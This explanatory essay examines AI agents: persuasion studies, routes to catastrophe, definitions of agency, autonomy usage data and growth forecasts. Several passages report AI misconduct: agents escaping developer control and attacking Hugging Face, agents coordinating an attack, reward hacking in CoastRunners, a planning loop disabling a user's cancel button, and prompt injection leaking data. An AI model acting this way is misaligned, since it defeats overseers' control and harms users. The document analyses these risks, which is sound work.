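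The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

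In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even if each point of agreement translated into a point of the vote, a campaign that held one such conversation with a tenth of the electorate would gain only about 0.2 percentage points by election day. That could decide a very close election, but it is far from mass control of opinion. The participants were also paid, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger's chatbot.

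The AI in these experiments was barely an agent. It pursued an aim through half a dozen exchanges, but researchers chose the aim and found the audience, and the AI could only write. Agency made little difference to how strongly a single conversation affected people. It would matter more for reach, since an agent could find people, open accounts, start conversations and return when the effect wore off.

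In one operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the operators gave Claude about 8,400 messages by a real Iranian activist so that it could imitate his style, according to The Straits Times. The resulting account then talked to the activist's contacts, who seemed not to notice the impersonation. The operators needed little general persuasive skill because they were exploiting trust the activist had already earned.

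### Concentration of power

Persuasive AI could give more influence to people who already have a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Rich companies, campaigns and governments might get the best systems first and use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the AI would argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

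A more extreme fear is that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Someone attempting a coup usually needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Their ability to refuse protects people even under governments that care little about the law. A leader who could replace those people with AI would need far less human cooperation.

A chatbot can draft a decree or suggest whom to arrest, but it can't make the arrest. To replace people who might refuse its orders, a regime would need AI systems that act, such as agents that run government offices and weapons that choose their own targets. The Straits Times reports that developers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and that Anthropic banned the accounts. Non-agentic AI could help a regime find opponents in surveillance data, but the regime would still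 need people to act on the results.

The most extreme version of this danger therefore almost requires agents, though they needn't be misaligned. An agent that always obeyed would be the most useful kind to a would-be dictator. Completely solving the problem of unintended goals would do nothing to prevent this use, and might make it easier. Agents that refused illegal orders would offer some protection, but only if their owner couldn't train them to obey.

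### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse and misalignment from systemic risks, which come from how AI fits into the economy and society and don't require any single AI to behave badly. For example, people might come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, or lose their economic importance as machines do more of the work. Humans could slowly lose influence as a result, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

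Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend whether to grant each loan. At first, a loan officer rejects one recommendation in five. Over the years, the AI is right more often than she is, and her manager asks her to justify every disagreement, so she stops disagreeing. The AI still only answers questions, and she still signs the form, but she no longer decides anything. If the same thing happened in courts, ministries and company boards, people could hold every important position but have little influence.

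Competition could make it hard to stop relying on AI. A bank that returned to human judgement might lose money to its rivals, and a government that did so might fall behind other countries. Governments also have practical reasons to listen to their citizens, who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, those reasons would weaken.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents an extreme version of the idea, with stories in which humanity dies out and "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Such stories show how this could happen but give little indication of how likely it is. A slow process, unlike a sudden takeover, would also leave time to respond. Voters who noticed that they were losing influence could restrict the use of AI while they still had the power. The argument is strongest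 if each step has obvious benefits and the loss of influence is hard to see until late.

Agents would speed this process up, because a bank with a reliable agent would not need the loan officer. AI that could only give advice would leave more people in jobs where they could object, though they might not do so.

### Harm that has already happened

Most of the harm AI has caused so far did not require an agent. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. These cases include biased hiring and lending decisions, leaks of personal data, and crashes by self-driving cars, which do act on their own. In the United States, several families have sued chatbot makers, alleging that long conversations with a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. Courts have to decide whether the companies are responsible, but the alleged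 harm came entirely from conversation.

These cases show that AI can cause harm even when it only talks. They provide little evidence about catastrophe, which Grey and Segerie define as harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, because the harms on record affected individuals or particular groups.

### Which routes to catastrophe need an agent

In the table, "required" means that a route would not exist without AI agents, and "helpful" means that agents would make it easier or larger.

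| Route to catastrophe | Where the goal comes from | Is agency in the AI required? | What agents add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | The AI | Required | The goal, the plan and the resistance to correction |
| Biological attack | A person | Helpful; irrelevant to the danger of a design tool's output | Planning and checking that an unskilled attacker would do badly |
| Large cyberattack | A person or the AI | Helpful, and close to required for a few people to attack on a huge scale | The labour of many skilled hackers |
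| Mass persuasion | A person | Irrelevant within one conversation; helpful for reaching many people | Finding an audience and returning to it |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A person | Helpful; required if AI is to replace soldiers and officials | Workers who do not refuse orders |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Helpful | Faster replacement of people in work and decisions |

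The entry for cyberattacks reflects how developers now define the danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed such guidance might fall below the threshold even if it knew just as much about security.

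Bengio said in his speech that all the catastrophic scenarios arise because people build machines that are agents. If he meant the loss of human control to an AI, he was right, almost by definition. But the claim is too strong if it covers every catastrophe that AI might cause. His later paper, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), lists destruction by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones alongside loss of control. People supply the goals in both cases, and an AI that never pursued a goal of its own could contribute to either.

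The evidence suggests that agents are necessary for one of the six routes to harm and for the extreme form of another, and that they would make the other four easier. Agency therefore seems to raise the danger of AI in general, but AI without it still calls for caution, especially in biology, where the most important protections are those that stop people from obtaining the tools and materials.

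## Is there a clear line between agents and other AI?

Comparing agents with other AI assumes that people can tell which systems are agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of "agent" is widely accepted. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people apply the term to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

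If agents differed from other AI in kind, a developer could avoid their special dangers by not building any. But people have to choose where to draw the line if the difference is only one of degree, and a system just below that line will be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

### The case for a separate category

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that agency leads to harms that differ from those of ordinary software bugs. One of their examples is reward hacking by an agent that had learned to maximise its score in the video game CoastRunners. The agent left the course and drove in circles indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race.

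Chan and colleagues associate agency with four characteristics, which *The AI Agent Index* also uses. The table applies them to their paper's example of compiling a literature review.

| Characteristic | What it measures | With a search engine | With a more agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | The user types every query | The user names a topic |
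| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | The user reads the papers and writes the review | The system reads them and writes it |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective | It ranks results for one query | It works towards a finished review |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time | Each search stands alone | What it reads first affects where it looks next |

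These characteristics matter most in combination. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they make. People give up several checks at once when they give a system an open-ended goal, let it act directly and leave it to plan hundreds of steps.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less. They also describe dangers from interactions among many agents, such as collusion and failed coordination. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised an attack together, which chatbots that never exchange messages with each other could not do.

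These are good reasons to pay special attention to agents, but they do not draw a sharp line between agents and other AI. Chan and colleagues deliberately avoid a yes-or-no definition. Two properties come close to one: the system's output can change something before a person sees it, and the results of each action return to the system as input for the next. A chatbot answering a single question has neither property.

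A smart thermostat has both, however. It turns on the heating without asking, measures the new temperature and adjusts again. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) describes smart thermostats as agents on a continuous spectrum. A boundary that puts thermostats on the same side as Claude Mythos 5 may be clear, but it helps little in judging danger. The important differences between the two systems, such as how much they can affect and how far ahead they can plan, are differences of degree.

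### Turning a predictor into an agent

The best argument against a fixed boundary is that a short program can turn a system that only makes predictions into an agent. Suppose someone has a model that estimates probabilities and wants it to arrange the restaurant dinner. The program works as follows:

1. It records the goal, the actions so far and the latest result, such as "no table at eight".
2. For each possible next action, it asks the model how likely the dinner is to take place if the program takes that action.
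3. It carries out the action with the highest estimate.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again, until the table is booked.

If G is the goal, h the record so far and a a possible action, the program chooses

a* = argmax P(G | h, a)

which means the action that makes the goal most probable. Say the model gives 80% for booking at half past seven, 60% for trying another restaurant and 20% for waiting for a cancellation. The program books the table for half past seven. The model has only answered three questions about probability, and it would have given the same answers to someone who had no interest in the dinner.

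Suppose the possible actions include disabling the user's cancel button. Users sometimes change their minds, so the model correctly estimates that disabling the button would raise the chance of the dinner to 85%, and so the program disables it. The argument about off switches therefore applies to the model and program together, even though the model has no preference about whether anyone cancels.

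Most scaffolding in use prompts a language model for the next action. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the program AutoGPT already did this by chaining calls to GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues concede that the same approach would work with the non-agentic system they propose.

So nobody can tell whether a model is an agent by examining the model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly say that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. But the distinction is still meaningful. A predictor on a disconnected computer cannot book a table, and a person who carries out its suggestions by hand can refuse any of them. A developer can also try to stop customers from putting a model in a loop to make it an agent, unless it has released the model openly.

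Some predictors may influence the world even without such a program. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that an algorithm meant to predict what users like can have an incentive to change what they like, depending on its training. Making users easier to predict makes its predictions more accurate.

### Two attempts to grade agency

If agency comes in degrees, researchers can try to measure it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales from 0 to 5. Three of them are autonomy, the ability to act without outside direction; generality, the range of tasks a system can do; and goal complexity, which ranges from having no goal to generating new goals without limit.

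Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's fourth scale, efficacy, combines the size of a system's effects with where they occur: in a simulation, in the real world through people, or directly in the physical world. A system that can only observe scores 0. Otherwise the score rises by one for each step up in size or setting, so a robot with minor effects on physical objects scores 3, the same as a program with complete control of a simulation. They offer these scores as rough guides.

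Their examples show how gradual the change from chatbot to agent can be. On every scale except autonomy, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores higher than AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is only one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on three of the scales and equal to it in generality.

The efficacy scale also has no setting for systems that act directly on real computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took private data from a real company without needing people to carry out their actions and without handling physical objects.

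Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, use a single scale based on how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing the program does next |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and what it does next |
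| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the model writes and runs |

They argue that risk rises with each level because people give up more control. In a simple processor, an inaccuracy only produces a false statement. In a model that chooses tools, it can lead to the wrong choice, and in a multi-step agent, errors can build on one another. At the first four levels, developers decide which code is available, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create a security breach that its developers did not foresee.

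Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because they find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People caught the error by comparing warning systems. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence or compensate for human mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AGI.

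Their own analysis also supports the view that most of the risks are not unique to agents. They consider 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For seven of them, they find risks that come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. For three others (assistiveness, efficiency and relevance), greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. They find a risk that simply grows with autonomy for only four values: flexibility, privacy, safety and security. Those four cover much of what people fear from agents, including leaked data and actions outside the limits people set.

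The claim that risk rises with each level of autonomy rests mostly on reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm. The top level is also ambiguous. In their table it includes any model that writes and runs new code, which would cover ordinary coding assistants, but elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban on the narrower group is much easier to defend, because it would mainly require developers to keep effective limits in place, while a ban on the broader group would prohibit products that many programmers use every day.

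### Hard cases

The table applies both gradings to six systems. The chess scores follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of AlphaGo, and the others are estimates based on their definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Router |
| Trading algorithm that follows fixed rules | 4 | 3–4 | 1 | 1 | Router |
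| Weapon that selects and attacks targets | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Router, if the model only decides whether to fire |
| Research assistant that only reads | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Multi-step agent |
| Coding agent whose user approves every step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Fully autonomous, by the table's wording |
| Coding agent that needs no approval | 4 | 3–4 | 4 | 3 | Fully autonomous, by the table's wording |

A chess engine pursues a goal, plans far ahead and finds winning moves without being told how. It has most of what Chan and colleagues mean by agency, but its moves affect only the game.

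A trading algorithm is almost the opposite. It may do no planning and follow rules that a programmer wrote out in full, but it spends real money without a person's approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. The two could use the same model and make the same mistakes, but a person has a chance to reject a bad recommendation before the trade is made.

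Autonomous weapons are the clearest case against using a single scale. A weapon's model might decide only whether an object is a target, which would put it near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' levels, but a wrong decision could kill someone. Their scale measures a model's control over a program, so a weapon can rank below an assistant that summarises articles.

Read-only access is not always as safe or as limited as it sounds. The research assistant cannot change what it reads, but it chooses its own sources over many steps and influences the person who reads its report. If it reads pages on the open internet, it also sends a request for each one, and prompt injection could make it include private information in such a request.

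Two coding agents may run on the same model and write the same code but differ in whether the user can stop a harmful command before it runs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale captures this difference, but Mitchell and colleagues' levels do not. The difference can depend on a single setting in the product.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change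 from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

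Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with eight when the user controlled the details.

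Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, so people supervised less where mistakes may be harder to notice.

These figures probably overstate human control. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The study of decisions also left out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use. Even so, the data show that autonomy varies widely within one product and that the same person may allow more of it over time, so a label attached to Claude Code at its release could not have captured these differences.

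### Agents as a risk factor

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, an Australian government summary. Agents are not a separate class but appear under malfunctions, as does loss of control. The report warns that agents' failures are more dangerous because people have less chance to intervene before harm occurs.

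The report, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could escape their developer's control for days, but it did not meet that definition because the company eventually shut the agents out.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes growing concern that powerful agents could be a risk factor for misuse, loss of control and crises of accountability. "Risk factor" is a useful term here. Smoking is a risk factor for several diseases, though it isn't a disease itself, and doctors have good reason to ask about it. Similarly, an agent's abilities can make several kinds of harm more likely, and people can track those abilities without treating agents as a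 harm in themselves.

### What a blurred boundary is good for

People can choose safeguards without drawing a sharp line between agents and other AI. Someone installing a coding tool needs to know what it can do without approval, which of its actions are irreversible and who can stop it, whether or not everyone would call it an agent.

Researchers can also measure the use of agents if they choose a definition and keep to it. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This definition would include some very simple systems, but it lets the company compare usage from month to month. Comparing its figures with those of a researcher who used a narrower definition would be misleading. Laws need firmer definitions, since companies must know in advance which rules apply to them.

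The line between agents and other AI is least reliable as a guarantee of safety. If customers can connect a model to tools and run it in a loop, its developer cannot promise that it will remain harmless because it is "not an agent". Any such promise has to cover who can use the model and what they can connect it to.

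## How could agents transform science and the economy?

When AI takes over most of a job, the steps left to people set the pace of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days. People still need 20 days to choose the next step, check the results and pass them on, so the project takes 28 days and runs 3.6 times as fast. If AI takes over a share s of the original time and works k times faster than people,

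speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When s is 0.8, the project can never run more than five times as fast, because people still have to do 20 days of work. An AI a hundred times faster than people would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. If the original AI instead took over 99 of the 100 days of work, the project would take 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2.

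A better chatbot mainly raises k, though it can also save people some time on corrections. Turning the model into an agent raises s, because the agent decides what to do next and does it. On a long job, a fairly good model that works alone could therefore save more time than a much better one that waits for instructions.

The same change makes the project riskier. People spend 20 days on the 28-day version and only one on the 10.9-day version. Some of the 19 days removed were spent copying results from one program to another, which can be cut safely. The rest included checks in which someone might have caught a mistake or stopped an agent that was exceeding its task. In the formula, cutting an hour of checking saves as much time as cutting an hour of copying, so a company competing on speed gains equally from either.

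### Amodei's virtual biologist

The best-known case for benefits on this scale is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei predicted that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, powerful AI would bring about progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. He thought such AI could exist as early as 2026. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the advances Amodei imagines include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

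Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He also defines it as an agent that can use a computer as a remote employee would, work alone for weeks, and control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. He stresses that he means a virtual biologist, not a tool for analysing data.

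Amodei estimates that about one major advance a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these advances, partly because the same few researchers often make several of them. Many also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often.

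Some of this work does not need an agent. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without pursuing any goal in the world, and a system that only answered questions might have suggested editing genes with CRISPR. Agency matters when a project takes months and each step depends on the others, such as choosing an experiment, arranging for a laboratory to run it, working out why it failed and designing the next one. A scientist could do all this with an AI adviser, but the number of projects would then depend on the number of scientists able to lead them. Amodei's forecast requires many more project leaders than that.

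Speeding up a single project tenfold would require s to be at least 0.9, even if the AI's own work took no time. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and if waiting for them takes up a quarter of a project, the project can be sped up at most fourfold. Amodei accepts this limit and is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. His case for faster progress relies on running many projects at once. If each project still takes four years but ten times as many are under way, discoveries arrive ten times as often. This works only for projects that don't need one another's results, which he believes is true of many and perhaps most. It would also take much more laboratory capacity.

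Trials on patients also cause delays. Amodei argues they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug would fit his forecast. A year is more plausible for a vaccine than for a drug against ageing, whose effects could take decades to appear. He hopes better laboratory models will reduce the need for repeated trials, but this is one of the less certain parts of his case.

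In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared in one country. He answers that they might be the most serious threat in a century. He still expects "a hugely better world" if people overcome the risks, and he thinks the odds of that are good.

He also describes harms that could follow even if the AI behaved well. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he worries that wealth could become so concentrated that ordinary citizens have no political influence. Rapid advances in biology might also go wrong, for example if attempts to make people more intelligent made them less stable.

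### Why forecasts of growth differ so much

In the same essay, Amodei describes how farm workers kept their jobs for a long time as machines improved. When machines do 90% of a job, workers can spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so each produces ten times as much. The speed-up formula gives the same result when s is 0.9 and the machines take no time. The remaining human work limits output, but employers still pay people to do it. Economists disagree about what happens when AI can do that part too.

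*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines the case in which AI can substitute for human labour in most or all tasks. Today, a country can invest in more machines, but it cannot build more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI could do the workers' tasks, investment could supply both. Doubling the machines and the AI workers would roughly double output, and the additional AI researchers would raise output further by finding better methods. The larger economy could then invest more, and growth would speed up.

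In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is Y = AK^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and AI workers, and β measures how much output rises as that stock grows. Growth accelerates if β + r exceeds 1, where r measures how strongly research effort improves technology. They use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the US economy, which already allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Growth would then accelerate for any β above 0.68, including values below 1, where doubling K would less than double output if technology stayed the same.

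Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast the economy could grow without any new technology. If the hardware and electricity for an AI worker cost about $15,000, an economy that saved 20% of its income could grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. That cost depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At ten times the cost, growth above 30% looks unlikely, although the price of computing has been falling. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn against high confidence in that figure.

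Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach much lower figures because they treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. They call the slowest tasks weak links. A factory with unlimited design work but only one electrician still has to wait for the electrician. The strength of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

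(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is the upper limit of the speed-up formula, so automating 80% of the economy would multiply output by five. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which the same automation would only about double output. In one illustration, they assume that thinking work that could be done remotely makes up half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of this work would raise output by less than a fifth.

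These figures assume that people whose work AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what happens if those people and all other resources do move. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, output then rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if nobody moves. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the lower figure is the better guide to the first few years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the hundredfold calculation less robust than their main arguments.

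Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, and people and resources move between tasks. If AI continues the trends of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast scenario breaks sharply with the past from the start, when growth is 4.2%, about twice the historical rate.

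The simulations depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period, and used the answers to estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The dates in the forecasts depend on this measurement, but the weak-link argument can be made without it.

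Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made the best-known low estimate. Jones and Tonetti report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect in that time by the average saving on that work, and assumed both were modest. For example, a 15% saving on 5% of all work raises productivity by 0.75% in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. This kind of calculation counts savings on existing work but leaves out discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made.

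| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Modest savings on a small share of work within ten years | Adds less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation follows the trends of American business | Economy grows 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | The whole economy automates like the computer industry | Economy grows nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
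| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace people in most or all tasks | Economy could grow more than 30% a year |

The forecasters differ mainly in how many essential tasks they expect to remain with people, and for how long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the dispute to weak links. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once AI can do every task, so they agree with Erdil and Besiroglu about the end point. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she expects automation to happen sooner.

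Agents could remove some weak links but not others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers invert matrices (a routine calculation) very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. An agent, unlike a calculator, can make that kind of decision. Jones and Tonetti's other examples include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An agent would need a robot to do either, and many families would still want a person to care for the patient.

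Because of weak links, agents may also become capable of serious damage while the economy is still growing slowly. Large gains require AI to take over nearly every task in the chain, but an attacker may need to break only one link. Jones gives the example of someone hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory with AI that is superhuman at software engineering.

### AI that speeds up AI research

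Agents could have their largest indirect effect in AI research, because better AI could help produce the next generation of AI. Improvements in algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model does more of the research, which leads to further improvements. Amodei thinks this loop has already started and wrote in 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. But full automation would not guarantee ever-faster progress, since each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

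Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop has to be. They call it self-sustaining if AI's own contribution is enough to make progress accelerate, with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. This requires

r × e × c > 1

where r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, e is how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

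They take r to be about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 6.5, which means tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The loop therefore becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises research output by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, an improvement leads to a second about 0.6 times its size, then a third about 0.35 times the size of the first, and so on. The loop more than doubles the original gain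 but eventually runs out.

The 9% could be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. It could also be too low for current models, because it is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the current figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and came from the same eight points, the current figure would again be 9%. The result is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but weak evidence about the next model.

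Two of the economists involved say much the same in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the loop could become self-amplifying before anyone saw progress speed up. Developers who waited for a visible acceleration might therefore notice the change too late. The paper also says that rapid progress can happen without a self-amplifying loop.

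Several bottlenecks could stop the loop. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones to people. Such an agent produces a burst of progress and then much less. The loop might also improve AI mainly at work a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research could then accelerate while medicine and most of the economy continued at their usual pace.

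Loss of control is a particular concern here because people's remaining work includes deciding how to train and test the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous good in science and healthcare but might also make people more likely to lose control. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to add safeguards.

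### How quickly organisations would adopt agents

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the pace of economic change depends more on organisations than on AI's abilities. After a new model appears, companies have to build products with it, and people have to learn to use them. Businesses then have to reorganise, which can take decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

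In the speed-up formula, organisations choose s. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every decision keeps s low however good its agents are, and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are a good reason to require that approval. The evidence so far also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

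Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but says the delay will "merely buy us time". He says businesses are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology, and start-ups will either help slow companies to use it or replace them. Adopting agents may also require less reorganisation than adopting electric motors did, because an agent can use the same email and software as the employee whose work it takes over. Amodei's argument is more convincing for office work than for hospitals or power stations, where a start-up needs a licence before it can compete.

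Erdil and Besiroglu add that the potential profits would make AI very hard to hold back. For example, from the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took both abroad anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different obstacle, since a hospital can own an agent for years before trusting it to act alone.

The slow-adoption argument is weakest for AI companies themselves. They can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has access to it, so the research loop doesn't depend on adoption by hospitals or banks. It could still depend on public consent, because AI research needs data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

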